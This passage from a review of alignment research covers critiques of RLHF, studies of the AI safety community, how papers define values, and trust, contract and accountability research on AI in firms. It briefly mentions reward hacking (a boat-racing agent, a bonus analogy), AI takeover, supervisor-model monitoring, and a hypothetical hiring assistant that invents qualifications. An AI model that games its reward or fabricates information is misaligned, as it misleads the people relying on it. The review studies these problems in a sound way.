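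Dai also argued that the training changes how a chatbot sounds more than what the model has learned. When asked to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, ChatGPT invented "Mei Ling" and Claude invented "Mei Chen". Both described Mei as shy, studious and diligent. One prompt to each model is only anecdotal evidence, but it illustrates how a system can avoid racial slurs and still reproduce a stereotype.

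The commercial motive is well documented, since OpenAI itself gave it as a reason to keep the "alignment tax" low. But a technique can work even if a company has a commercial motive for using it. Dai's point about surface behaviour is therefore more serious than the point about profit, because it concerns whether the technique works.

Safety researchers have the same worry, as Dai acknowledged. Valenzuela and Harding report that participants at the Stanford workshop widely agreed that RLHF has limits, and that many thought it comes too late in a model's development. *What just happened?*, a post from inside the alignment field, describes the field's present approach as a "failed paradigm" and says that researchers find it hard to consider alternatives because they want to keep their place in existing networks of power and money.

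Another of Dai's arguments is weaker. Every route to an AI catastrophe requires people to hand important decisions to algorithms, and Dai thought that talk of immensely capable AI makes them more willing to do so. But people also delegate for ordinary reasons. Someone who lets an agent book and pay for flights wants to save time, and need not have any opinion about superintelligence.

### Who is in control?

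Marxian critics went further and denied that alignment is mainly a technical problem. They criticized the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in the development of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that it rested on three misconceptions.

One misconception was that AI has a will of its own. These critics argue that people have projected intentions onto unfamiliar machines since the Industrial Revolution because it is easier than understanding how the machines work. Another was that nobody controls AI's development. Drawing on the political theorist Langdon Winner, the critics reply that particular companies, governments and rulers choose what to build and how fast. The third was that better algorithms and better moral philosophy would bring AI back under control. The critics argue that if a powerful minority already controls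 AI, the problem is political, and the remedy is to give a say to the people whose labour and data go into the systems. That includes being able to refuse a system, as when protesters in San Francisco stopped the use of armed police robots in 2022.

The first charge does not apply to much of the research it targets. Russell's warning never depended on conscious machines, and OpenAI's boat-racing program, which had no will, went wrong because its reward was badly chosen. The second charge confuses control over a project with control over a system's behaviour. OpenAI decided to build the boat-racing program and could have switched it off at any time, but the boat still did not finish the race. Both the political question of who chooses the goal and the technical question of how to make a system pursue it remain.

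### The people who do alignment research

Other researchers studied the AI safety community. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) asked how this community developed and what keeps it going. From STS research on laboratories, they took the concept of an "epistemic culture", the habits and methods by which a group produces what it regards as knowledge.

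The people they studied came together around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into these causes. Some of the money freed computer science professors from teaching, and they saw it as an ordinary research grant. Ahmed also met people in clothing with effective altruist slogans who said, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community."

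Ahmed and colleagues analysed four places where the community recruits people and produces knowledge. Valenzuela and Harding summarise what Ahmed told the Stanford workshop about each:

- Web forums and career advice bring people in and record the community's ideas quickly. Moderators of the AI Alignment Forum admit only contributors they consider expert, so the forum does some of the work of a journal.
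- Forecasts of AI progress give people a reason to join, especially when progress comes sooner than forecast.
- Research is the most important of the four. Much of it comes from AI companies and from non-profits with effective altruist funding.
- Competitions with large prizes attract AI researchers from outside, but matter less than the others.

They concluded that these activities reinforce each other, and that members in companies, universities and policy organisations carry the community's ideas into public debate. They also criticised the community's proposals for converging on a narrow set of technical solutions. In a related project, which Princeton CITP describes as a study of the work practices of people in alignment, Ahmed and others looked at the research from the researchers' own point of view. They found that the researchers had no agreed way to measure progress, which is understandable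 because "alignment" can refer to making a chatbot polite or to preventing an AI takeover.

Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, so it is hard to tell which of their findings are specific to AI safety. Most young fields have their own jargon, favourite texts and friendly funders, as did the cancer researchers Fujimura studied. Their description may also fit fewer AI safety authors than it once did, since most safety papers at the main machine learning conferences in 2026 had no known connection to the established safety organisations.

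Responses from the community varied. When someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, none of the three comments discussed its findings, and one complained that the large blocks of text were hard to read. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts the paper's point that a close community that relies on trust and reputation risks becoming a monoculture, and objects only that Ahmed and colleagues set no standards for good research. It proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials, document their work and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders could challenge a claim without knowing anyone involved.

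The code would help with errors but less with the choice of questions, because a community can publish everything it does and still study only what interests its members. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly observes that separation from universities freed safety researchers from academic baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of academia's strengths.

### Whose values?

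The most common criticism of alignment research is that it refers to "human values" without specifying whose. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested this criticism against the literature in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. The six researchers work at Google, universities and the OECD, so the criticism no longer comes only from outside AI companies.

They started with four influential papers, including OpenAI's on InstructGPT, and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two members of the team read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. The table gives the main results and how often the two readers agreed.

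| What Smart and colleagues found | Share of papers | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|
| Does not refer to any specific group whose values AI should follow | 91% | 80% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% |
| Describes values "thinly", without their social context | 66% | 53% |
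| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

Utility maximisation treats a choice as an attempt to get the highest score on a single scale, as RLHF does with its reward model. A "thin" description of respect might be a politeness rating of four out of five, while a "thick" one would explain what respect for a grandparent involves in a particular family or culture. Smart and colleagues found thick descriptions in only 3% of the papers.

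The figures are less reliable than they look. Smart and colleagues report average agreement between readers of around 85%, but the rates for their 15 questions average about 70%. On the last two rows of the table, readers agreed only about half the time. Even the finding that 79% of papers fail to define values is uncertain, because two readers who each answered "no definition" at random 79% of the time would agree on 67% of papers. The team also reports that 29 papers stated the number of human raters, and that 77% of papers with human raters did not. These two figures can't both be right, because together they imply about 126 papers with human raters in a sample of 94.

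The choice of starting papers also matters because all four are about training models on people's preferences. Unsurprisingly, most papers citing them used preferences. A sample that started from Russell's or Gabriel's work might have contained many more definitions of values. The results describe the literature on preference training, which is influential enough to deserve the criticism, but not all research on alignment.

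Some safety researchers reply that the question can wait. In a 2023 paper that Smart and colleagues quote, Collin Burns and others assume that nobody needs to settle the philosophy of human values before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid the worst outcomes. This is a good answer when the goal is to avoid a takeover, which Catholics and atheists, or socialists and libertarians, can agree they do not want. But it does not help with a chatbot that already advises people about abortion or taxes, because any way of responding will suit some users' values better than others'.

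Another reply restates the criticism as a theorem. At the Stanford workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented a result, obtained with Simon Zhuang, about an optimiser whose objective omits some of the things a person cares about. Under mild assumptions, the optimiser eventually produces arbitrarily bad outcomes for that person, because it reduces what the objective omits to gain more of what it includes. Hadfield-Menell then let each of these things represent the interests of a different person. The same mathematics implies that people left out of the objective end up worse off than before.

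Suppose, with invented numbers, that a news site has 90 places a week on its front page, divided equally among sport, politics and local news, and that each kind of story has its own readers. If the site trains its recommender only on the clicks of sport and politics readers, each local story takes a place where a sport or politics story would earn more of those clicks, and in time local readers lose all 30 of their stories. According to Valenzuela and Harding, members of the workshop audience pointed out that this result depends on the features being independent. If politics readers also click on stories about the town council, some local news will survive.

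The theorem gives a reason to include more people but no method for doing so. Two companies presented attempts to include them at the same workshop. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind held focus groups with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latino people in the United States. The participants discussed a model's answers, and the researchers turned the discussions into rules for experts to review. These rules differed in important ways from those developers had written, and participants said the process made them feel empowered.

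Anthropic asked a representative sample of about 1,000 people in the US to vote on principles for a model and to propose their own. It then trained one model on the principles that had enough support and another on principles written by its staff. The two performed equally well, and the model trained on the public's principles showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

The audience doubted whether either method gave the public a real say. In the DeepMind study, employees of a leading developer had still written the rules, and participants asked why the white working class was not among the groups. Anthropic's method kept only principles that enough people supported, which may favour majority views. Deep Ganguli, who presented the work for Anthropic, welcomed that criticism.

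Companies continued along this path, and a sociologist objected in *What ought AI do?*. The paper opens with OpenAI in August 2025 and examines "collective alignment", the effort to find shared ideals for how AI should behave and build them into models. It draws on the late work of the sociologist Georg Simmel, who held that obligations grow out of a person's own life, not only from a general law. On this view, a company that used even a perfectly representative survey would still be treating what AI ought to do as something external that it can collect and install. The objection is deep, but it offers little guidance to developers, who have to choose some behaviour before releasing a model.

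Smart and colleagues noticed a trend in the opposite direction, which they call "alignment without humans". Some researchers now let one language model judge another's answers because human raters are slow, expensive or inconsistent. This removes people from one step, but Anthropic's experiment also used a language model to rank answers, and it gave the public more influence than OpenAI's 40 contractors had because the public had helped write the principles.

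Critics have also asked how such standards affect language. *The problem of alignment* (2025) uses theories of language to describe alignment as a way of regulating how people write and speak, one that treats unconventional text, like that of James Joyce, as an anomaly to correct. A reward model trained on the average rater's preferences would probably give such text a low score.

### A quarter of a conference

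By 2025, AI had become a major subject in STS. *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble* (Nafus, 2026) reports that 329 of the 1,389 presentations, roundtables and practical activities (24%) at that year's meeting of the Society for Social Studies of Science in Seattle were clearly about AI. Nafus judged by titles, sometimes with the help of the session's theme or knowledge of the speaker's work, and left out talks on data in general, social media and robotics, so the count is probably too low. The number of these contributions that were about alignment is unknown.

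Nafus had run a research laboratory at Intel and had seen how constant work on AI shapes what people notice, even when they resist it. The essay praises the quality of STS research on AI but questions its quantity. Funders reserve money for AI, universities advertise posts for AI specialists, and students follow their supervisors. Nafus argues that when funders decide which technology matters, other subjects lose out before anyone proposes them. When the anthropologist Annemarie Mol wrote a book about atherosclerosis, she could not assume that readers cared about the disease, so she had to show them what broader issue it illustrated. People who write about AI seldom have to take this useful step, and Nafus fears that much of their work neither influences policy nor offers new ideas.

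A single count cannot show that AI has displaced other research. Nafus did not rigorously trace earlier waves of interest, such as nanotechnology, but could not remember any in the past two decades that had spread so widely. Some of the 329 may also be older subjects under a new title. Nafus admits to having become skilled at fitting worthier interests under the label "AI", and others may have done the same with talks on surveillance or working conditions. If so, the 24% overstates how much research has disappeared, although the label may still change which questions scholars ask.

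Nafus was uneasy about adding up papers on "AI" at all, because of an objection by Suchman. In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, Suchman (2023) asked why people who disagree about almost everything about AI still agree that it is one thing. In passages that Downes quotes from this commentary, Suchman describes "AI" as a label for currently dominant techniques that extract statistical correlations from large datasets. The label suggests a definite object but is hard to define, and this "strategic vagueness" helps the technology's promoters. Critics can also strengthen the impression that AI is one thing, because arguing about whether it will save or destroy us assumes that there is an "it".

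The objection is stronger against some uses of "alignment" than others. OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3 concerned named models, a known group of raters and a particular set of prompts, and a critic can dispute each of them. The demand that "AI" be aligned with "human values" is not tied to any such details. Suchman's commentary casts doubt on the term "AI", and the survey by Smart and colleagues suggests that researchers seldom define "human values".

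## Information systems research since 2023: alignment with users, vendors and company policy

Critics in STS asked who decides what an AI system should be aligned with. Researchers in information systems (IS) faced a practical version of that question, because many organisations buy their AI from vendors. When a company uses an AI assistant for hiring, the vendor that built it, the managers who wrote the hiring policy, and the recruiters who choose whether to take the assistant's advice may want different things from it.

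### Trust in the maker and trust in the machine

In *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024) ran four randomised experiments to find out when trust in an AI system's creator, or vendor, carries over to the system. This is a case of "trust transference", in which trust in one party carries over to another that seems connected with it. Someone who trusts a bank may trust its app before trying it. They examined three attributes that they relate to alignment: how far the creator can steer the system, how far the user can, and how autonomous the system is.

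Trust in a system's creator carried over to the system more strongly when the creator could steer it, and less strongly when the user could steer it or when it was autonomous. A weaker carry-over does not mean less trust in the system, because users who can steer it themselves have less reason to judge it by its creator, whether they trust that creator or not.

Saffarizadeh and colleagues conclude that alignment research should consider whose goals and values a system should follow. They advise developers to abandon "one-size-fits-all" alignment because people's goals and values differ. Their framework comes from IS research on delegation, to which Baird and Maruping contributed, and they argue that it should cover the creator as well as the user and the system.

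An earlier experiment measured such effects on distrust instead of trust. Saffarizadeh reported it in *Conversational AI Agents* (2020), a doctoral dissertation that Keil supervised. Its three attributes, "inheritability", "trainability" and "freewill", closely resemble the later ones. Saffarizadeh recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of the 489 who passed attention checks.

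Participants first read about NextGen, a fictitious company. Some read reasons to trust it, and others read that it had harmed customers. They then read whether the design of its assistant, Amanda, let NextGen embed its own values in it, whether users could retrain Amanda, and whether Amanda could make choices based on its own objectives. Each of these four descriptions had two versions, and Saffarizadeh randomly assigned participants to one of the 16 combinations. An artificial voice read the descriptions aloud in the style of a newsreader to strengthen their effect.

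Participants then rated eight statements, including "Amanda is capable of deceiving users", on a seven-point scale, and their average rating was the measure of distrust. The table combines the dissertation's group averages, giving equal weight to the two versions of the statement about Amanda's own objectives.

| What participants read about Amanda | Distrust if NextGen seemed trustworthy | Distrust if NextGen had harmed customers | Difference |
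|---|---|---|---|
| NextGen cannot embed its values, and users cannot retrain it | 2.6 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| NextGen cannot embed its values, and users can retrain it | 2.9 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| NextGen can embed its values, and users cannot retrain it | 3.0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| NextGen can embed its values, and users can retrain it | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

NextGen's bad reputation did the most damage when only the company could shape Amanda, and hardly any when only users could.

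The evidence on autonomy is weaker. Participants who read that Amanda could choose its own objectives distrusted it about 0.7 of a point more. Saffarizadeh also predicted that autonomy would make the company's reputation matter less. The estimated reduction was 0.44 of a point, with a standard error of 0.26, which is significant only in a one-sided test. In the group averages, autonomy reduced the effect of NextGen's reputation in three of the four designs in the table, but increased it when both the company and users could shape Amanda.

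In the 2020 dissertation, Saffarizadeh wrote of "value congruency" between a user and an AI agent, and the chapter's reference list includes no AI safety research. By 2024, Saffarizadeh and colleagues were calling very similar attributes "alignment-related" and listed "AI alignment" as a keyword. The new term therefore seems to have been applied to an existing line of research.

Amanda, the assistant in the dissertation's experiment, did not exist, so the results show how people respond to a description of whose interests an assistant serves, whether or not the description is true. Saffarizadeh advises developers to "design or present" their agents as less dependent on the creator, but a company that changed only the presentation could reduce distrust without giving users any more control.

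In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) ask whether users' trust is justified. A trust score can't answer that, because the trust it measures may be misplaced. The dissertation suggests that false reassurance would most affect whether people delegate critical tasks, where mistakes are most serious. Distrust of Amanda explained about 24% of the variation in people's willingness to delegate critical tasks to it, such as monitoring their health, but only 5% for tasks such as buying groceries.

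### When the assistant contradicts the company

The employer that uses an AI system can also affect how much people trust the system. Ghasemaghaei (2026), in *When Talk and Walk Diverge*, presented 349 employees with a hiring scenario. "Talk" was the organisation's stated hiring policy, and "Walk" was what the AI recommended. Ghasemaghaei calls an inconsistency between them "organizational-AI misalignment". For example, a company might promise to hire from a wide range of backgrounds but use an assistant that recommends a candidate from the usual one.

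The inconsistency made employees more likely to feel that the organisation had broken its psychological contract with them, meaning the written or unwritten obligations they believed it had. This feeling reduced their trust in the AI's integrity, and they relied less on its recommendation. Trust in integrity concerns a system's principles, not its competence, so recruiters might lose it even if they thought the assistant assessed candidates well. The damage to trust in the AI came from a promise the employer appeared to break, whereas in the NextGen experiment a company's bad reputation damaged its product.

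Ghasemaghaei also found that among employees who considered AI less opaque, trust was more likely to lead to reliance, but a broken psychological contract provoked a stronger negative reaction. These findings concern employees' existing perceptions of AI, and people who find AI easy to understand may differ in other ways, such as technical experience. An employer therefore can't assume that explaining its hiring assistant would produce the same pattern.

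Some employees read a policy that prioritized performance, and others read one that promised diversity. The backlash was stronger when the AI contradicted the diversity policy, which expressed values. Ghasemaghaei ran this analysis after the main study, so a new study needs to confirm the result.

In this research, an AI system is aligned if its recommendations match the organisation's stated policy, whether or not that policy is good. If a company openly preferred the graduates of one university, an assistant that shared the preference would be aligned. An assistant would also be aligned if the company rewrote its policy to match the assistant's recommendations. Lower reliance on the assistant is not always a bad result, since a recruiter who rejects a recommendation that breaks the policy is following the policy. The employees' answers also leave out the views of the applicants, who have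 the most to lose.

### What a buyer cannot see

In *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025) focus on the organisation that chooses, adapts and uses a model. They define the alignment problem as a difference between an AI's behaviour and what its designers intended or its users expected. Following Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, they treat it as a principal-agent problem in which the organisation is the principal and the language model is its agent.

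Their LLM ATLAS framework distinguishes two things a principal may not know. Hidden characteristics are qualities the agent has before the contract begins. In the standard example, used-car buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so owners of good cars can't find buyers and leave the market. Hidden actions are what the agent does after the contract begins, when the principal can't check. For instance, a project manager with a deadline may prefer to deliver poor software on time rather than good software late.

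Economists have proposed remedies for both. When the agent's characteristics are hidden, it can signal its quality by providing information, as a job applicant does with a degree, or the principal can screen the agent by investigating it. When the agent's actions are hidden, the principal can monitor the agent or offer it incentives, which Kaltenpoth and Müller call "bonding". They looked for hidden characteristics or actions in each of five phases of adopting a language model, and matched what they found with methods from the alignment literature.

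| Phase | What the organisation cannot easily see | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the business problem | Nothing related to alignment | None |
| Acquiring data | Errors and biases in a large dataset | Signalling: documentation of the data, and collections of answers that people have written or checked. Screening: a close analysis of the data |
| Selecting a model | How well aligned each candidate is | Signalling: documentation of the model and published test results. Screening: the organisation's own tests, including prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour |
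| Training and evaluating the model | What the model learns from further training | Bonding: training on good answers or human preferences, careful prompts, and documents on which to base answers. Screening: the same tests again |
| Deploying and monitoring the model | What the model does in use | Monitoring: a second model as supervisor, fact-checking and detection of toxic language |

A company choosing a model for its hiring assistant could start with the vendor's documentation, which is a signal. It could then screen the model by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. It would repeat the test after any further training, which might introduce a new bias.

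The framework's main strength is that it shows an organisation when each method is useful. Surveys of alignment methods usually group them by technique, which is little help to a buyer who can't retrain a vendor's model but can still test it. However, Kaltenpoth and Müller present the framework as a first proof of concept. They drew on existing reviews instead of doing a new literature search, and they have not tested whether organisations that use the framework end up with better-behaved models.

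The analogy with contracts is also inexact in places. In the used-car market, the seller knows the car's faults, and the car is not a party to the deal. Kaltenpoth and Müller treat the model as both seller and product, although the vendor writes the documentation and gains from the sale. A signal is also more convincing if the seller of a poor product would find it hard to fake, and a vendor can easily leave an embarrassing result out of its documentation. Some faults appear only when people use the model, so the vendor may not know about them and cannot signal them.

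Kaltenpoth and Müller call reinforcement learning from human feedback the clearest example of bonding, because it rewards good answers as a company might reward a project manager for satisfying users. But a bonus changes only the manager's incentives, whereas training changes the model itself, and the model usually receives no further rewards once it is in use. If a company buys a model, the vendor has also already done much of this training, based on its own idea of a good answer.

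The framework's most important gap is in its first phase, defining the business problem, where Kaltenpoth and Müller find no agency problem. This follows from their focus on what the organisation can't see in the model. But in Russell's version of the alignment problem, and in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's, the problem starts when people specify the wrong goal. If a company asks for an assistant that finds applicants like its most successful past employees, the assistant may do exactly that and reproduce the prejudices that affected past careers. Model documentation and monitoring will not help much if the company checks only whether the assistant does what it asked.

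### Norms without the word "alignment"

Some IS research deals with closely related problems in other terms. In *Guardrails for Human-AI Ecologies*, Grisold, Berente and Seidel (2025) ask how managers can get groups of people and AI agents to work together in unplanned situations, and they base their answer on social norms. The word "alignment" does not appear in the article's title or abstract, or in the title of any of the 15 research articles in the same issue of MIS Quarterly (December 2025), though several of those are about bias or other harms from algorithms.

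Grisold and colleagues combine the theory of social norms with predictive processing, a theory from cognitive science in which the mind constantly predicts what will happen next and revises its model of the world when a prediction is wrong. In their account, people and AI agents follow a norm partly because they predict that others will follow it, and each correct prediction reinforces the norm. In an unfamiliar situation these predictions fail, the participants revise them, and a new norm can emerge.

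Suppose a company has a rule that its hiring assistant may not reject anyone without a recruiter's approval. One week the company receives ten times as many applications as usual, and the recruiters begin to approve rejections without reading them. The assistant adapts by sending longer lists with shorter explanations, and the recruiters come to expect these. Everyone's behaviour is predictable again and the work gets done, but the recruiters' approval no longer protects applicants.

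Grisold and colleagues recognise that emergent norms can be harmful. They propose that managers encode initial norms in a form that can evolve, monitor the outcomes, and intervene if needed. In the example, managers might notice that recruiters were spending only seconds on each rejection and limit how many they could approve in an hour. Predictability alone would be a poor goal, although the published subtitle includes "design for predictability", because an assistant that rejected every applicant over 50 would be easy to predict. Much therefore depends on the guardrails managers set. Managers can use the theory's procedure to enforce their own values, which applicants may not share.

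In the talk *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield (2025), who co-wrote the work on incomplete contracts, makes a similar case using the word "alignment". She again prefers shared norms to individual preferences as the target for AI systems. She adds that the systems should adapt as those norms change, and that a fixed document such as a constitution is not enough. Hadfield's systems adapt to the norms of human societies, whereas in Grisold and colleagues' theory AI agents help to create the norms.

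### The older sense continues

IS scholars still study business-IT alignment, and now apply the idea to AI. In *Strategic Alignment of Artificial Intelligence Capabilities with Business Strategy and Value Creation*, Ikart (2026) reviewed 79 publications on how firms get lasting value from AI. Ikart screened 1,688 publications found by searching for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "strategic information technology", kept 63, and added 16 by following citations backwards and forwards.

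The review builds on Henderson and Venkatraman's model, which in Ikart's view does not explain how firms keep creating value as conditions change. Ikart therefore adds dynamic capabilities theory, which concerns how firms combine and reorganise their resources over time. The main conclusion is that AI creates value only when combined with suitable data, processes, skills and leadership. A firm can gain an advantage by building AI into its own data and routines, but installing the same standard AI product as its competitors only lets it keep up with them.

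This conclusion is plausible but hard to test. If a firm profits from AI, an observer can credit good alignment, and if it doesn't, the observer can blame poor alignment. To avoid this circularity, researchers would have to measure alignment before they knew the results. The review lists "collaborative synthesis" among its safeguards against bias, but Ikart is the only author, and readers can't tell who else checked the classification of the studies.

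A product can be aligned in one sense and misaligned in the other. A hiring assistant that cuts recruitment costs, runs on the company's existing software and supports its plan to expand is well aligned in Ikart's sense. If it also invents qualifications for some applicants, it is misaligned in the machine learning sense. A scrupulously honest assistant would be aligned in the machine learning sense but would not serve the company's strategy if the company had stopped hiring.

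Readers can tell the senses apart by looking at what would count as misalignment. In the machine learning sense it is something the AI does, such as giving a false answer, while in the older sense it is a mistake in running the firm, such as buying AI that nobody is trained to use. The reference list is another clue, as Ikart cites Henderson and Venkatraman, while Kaltenpoth and Müller cite Gabriel and OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. Keywords are not enough, because Ikart discusses bias, transparency and human oversight, which also feature in AI ethics, and both Ikart and Ghasemaghaei write about "misalignment" in organisations.

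| Work | What must fit | What it must fit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saffarizadeh and colleagues | An AI system's goals and values | Those of its user or its creator | Users' trust in experiments |
| Ghasemaghaei | An AI's recommendation | The organisation's stated policy | Employees' trust and reliance in a scenario |
| Kaltenpoth and Müller | A language model's behaviour | The organisation's intentions, and human and social values | Existing reviews of alignment methods |
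| Grisold and colleagues (without the word) | The conduct of people and AI agents | Norms, within managers' guardrails | Theoretical argument |
| Ikart | A firm's AI capabilities | Its strategy and organisation | 79 publications on AI and business |

Ghasemaghaei's study falls between the two senses. The organisation sets the standard, as in business-IT alignment, but the standard applies to the AI's behaviour. Classifying the article only by its references to organisations would wrongly group it with Ikart's review.

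### How the behaviour got there

These papers draw attention to buyers and users, whereas definitions in machine learning often group designers, users and society together as if they all wanted the same thing. Saffarizadeh gives the example of a voice assistant asked for the best restaurant nearby. It may recommend the one that suits the user or the one that suits the company behind the assistant, and researchers can study how users respond to this conflict of interest. Kaltenpoth and Müller point out that when a company's chatbot fails, customers usually blame that company, even if it bought the model from another firm.

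But the wishes of several parties can conflict. Kaltenpoth and Müller want models to fit human, organisational and social values, but do not explain which should prevail when a profitable practice harms the public. Saffarizadeh and colleagues advise taking account of individual users' values, which raises a similar problem because some users would steer an assistant towards harming other people.

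The papers are less informative about how training produces an AI system's behaviour. In the dissertation's experiment, half the participants read that Amanda's design did not allow NextGen to embed its own values. Such an assistant would be very hard to build because someone has to choose the training data and the objective. Saffarizadeh explains in the same chapter that these choices can heavily bias what an AI learns. Even users who can retrain an assistant do so within limits set by its maker. The experiment therefore measured reactions to a more complete separation between maker and product than real products can achieve.

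The same gap makes Ghasemaghaei's results harder to act on. A hiring assistant might contradict company policy because it learned from biased past decisions, because the vendor trained it to favour some other quality, or because nobody gave it the policy. Recruiters would see the same recommendation in each case and might lose trust equally. But the company would need new training data in the first case, a different model or further training in the second, and perhaps only a better prompt in the third.

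Kaltenpoth and Müller come closest, since they describe the steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback. They warn that the data may leave out some situations, but they do not discuss reward hacking. They could have reached this problem from their comparison with a bonus. A project manager whose pay depends on user satisfaction can improve the software, but can also send the questionnaire only to users who already like it.

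## Management research since 2023: alignment with the organisation

Management scholars now write about two kinds of AI alignment. The first concerns the people who build and use AI, and whether those accountable for a system can also control it. Research on this has appeared in a leading management journal. The second concerns whether a model makes the decisions a particular firm would want. This research is newer, and most of it is in preprints and unpublished manuscripts.

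### Control and accountability

In *Taming artificial intelligence* (*Academy of Management Review*, 2026), work and organisational psychologist Gudela Grote, organisational behaviour researcher Sharon Parker and information scientist Kevin Crowston ask how organisations can reduce the risks of AI systems that even their developers do not fully understand. They want to align control with accountability, and do not discuss how to give a system the right goals.

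By their definition, people have control when they understand what is happening and can influence it in predictable ways. People are accountable when they must justify their conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, such as an employer, a regulator or a court. Control lets people prevent harm, and accountability motivates them to do so. The theory's first proposition is therefore that the better the two are aligned, the more able and willing developers and users are to achieve good outcomes and avoid bad ones, which reduces the risks of AI.

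Misalignment takes two forms. Suppose a hospital buys a system to look for tumours in scans. Radiologists are accountable without having control if they must answer for every diagnosis but cannot tell why the system flagged a scan. The developer has control without being accountable if it can change the system at any time but its contract excludes liability for missed tumours. Both can occur together, as when the developer uses the contract to pass its responsibility to the radiologists.

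Grote and colleagues assign accountability for a radiology system's diagnoses according to how far the system adapts by itself. They would hold the radiologists accountable if the system is simple enough to explain and leaves the final decision to them. If it is too complex for that, accountability moves to the developers, who can "freeze" it once it is accurate enough. If the system keeps learning from new scans, even the developers have only partial control. They exercise it through constant testing and limits on use, such as accepting only scans like those the system learned from. If senior managers push developers beyond what they can control, the managers should answer for the results.

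Because such a system changes as people use it, nobody can settle these questions once and for all. Grote and colleagues therefore want the people involved to negotiate throughout the system's life. If each side treats the other's gain as its own loss, everyone will try to get as much control and as little accountability as possible. But the developer might notice that radiologists would make fewer errors with a more transparent system, and that fewer errors would mean fewer claims against the developer. The two sides are more likely to reach agreements that benefit both if they share information and consider each other's perspective. In one real case, researchers and a public health agency developed a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool together, and chose a model that everyone could understand over a slightly more accurate but far more complex one.

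Nobody has yet tested the theory's six propositions. The theory is least convincing on power. Grote and colleagues hope that powerful companies will accept accountability once it becomes a shared norm and they see that cooperation benefits them, but their own examples include Tesla resisting a safety regulator's questions about Autopilot and Uber refusing to disclose its algorithms. A hospital may get a fair agreement if it can switch suppliers, but it has much less to bargain with if it depends on a single one.

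A system that misses tumours because it learned the wrong objective is misaligned in the machine learning sense, even if the hospital has allocated responsibility well. The theory concerns whether someone has both the means and a reason to correct it.

### A firm's values as a formula

Other researchers try to align the model itself with a firm. In *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, Foster and Rawski tested whether an AI manager can learn how much weight a firm gives to different groups. Both work at Ivey Business School in Canada and, according to one copy of the manuscript, submitted it to the management journal *Organization Science*.

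Foster and Rawski start from agency theory. Since a firm can design an AI agent's preferences, the agent could in principle be what their slides call a "perfect surrogate". The firm would pay to build in the right preferences instead of paying bonuses, and any remaining loss would come from building them in imprecisely.

They express those preferences as a formula, in which a higher number means a better decision for the firm:

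utility = (a·S^ρ + b·E^ρ + c·C^ρ + d·P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

S is the firm's profit, which goes to shareholders. E is what employees earn above the lowest wage they would accept, C is what consumers gain by paying less than they were willing to pay, and P is the benefit to the public. The weights a, b, c and d add up to 1 and show how much importance the firm gives each group. The exponent ρ determines how easily a gain for one group makes up for another's loss. At ρ = 1, a dollar for one group replaces a dollar for another if their weights are equal. Lower values of ρ favour balanced outcomes.

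The options in this table come from one of Foster and Rawski's scenarios, in which the AI manager sets a wage. Consumers gain 1,290 and the public 1,563 whatever wage it sets. The last two columns apply the formula with equal weights.

| Wage | Shareholders | Employees | Utility if ρ = 1 | Utility if ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.07 | 2,029 | 446 | 1,332 | 1,294 |
| $8.03 | 1,564 | 912 | 1,332 | 1,325 |
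| $8.19 | 1,486 | 989 | 1,332 | 1,327 |
| $11.32 | −31 | 2,507 | 1,332 | Undefined |

A higher wage only moves money from shareholders to employees, so at ρ = 1 all four options are equally good. At ρ = 0.75, the $8.19 wage is best because it divides the money most evenly. A firm that cared only about profit would pay $7.07. Foster and Rawski's non-profit organisation gives shareholders no weight, so it would pay $11.32 and lose money. The table's last entry is undefined because a negative number raised to the power 0.75 is not a real number, and Foster and Rawski don't explain how they scored such losses.

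They ran three experiments with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In each, the model chose among two to five options in 1,000 invented scenarios, and they estimated the weights that best explained its choices. The first experiment gave the model no information about the type of firm. In the second, the prompt described an industry and a strategic objective that suited a profit-maximising firm, a "symmetric" firm that values all groups equally, or a non-profit. For the third, they trained a separate version for each type of firm on 10,000 other scenarios. The training used pairs of answers, one defending the highest-utility option and one defending another, and made the first kind more likely.

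| Firm | Source of the weights | Shareholders | Employees | Consumers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained model | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Profit-maximising | Target | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Prompt | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | Training | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Symmetric | Target | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
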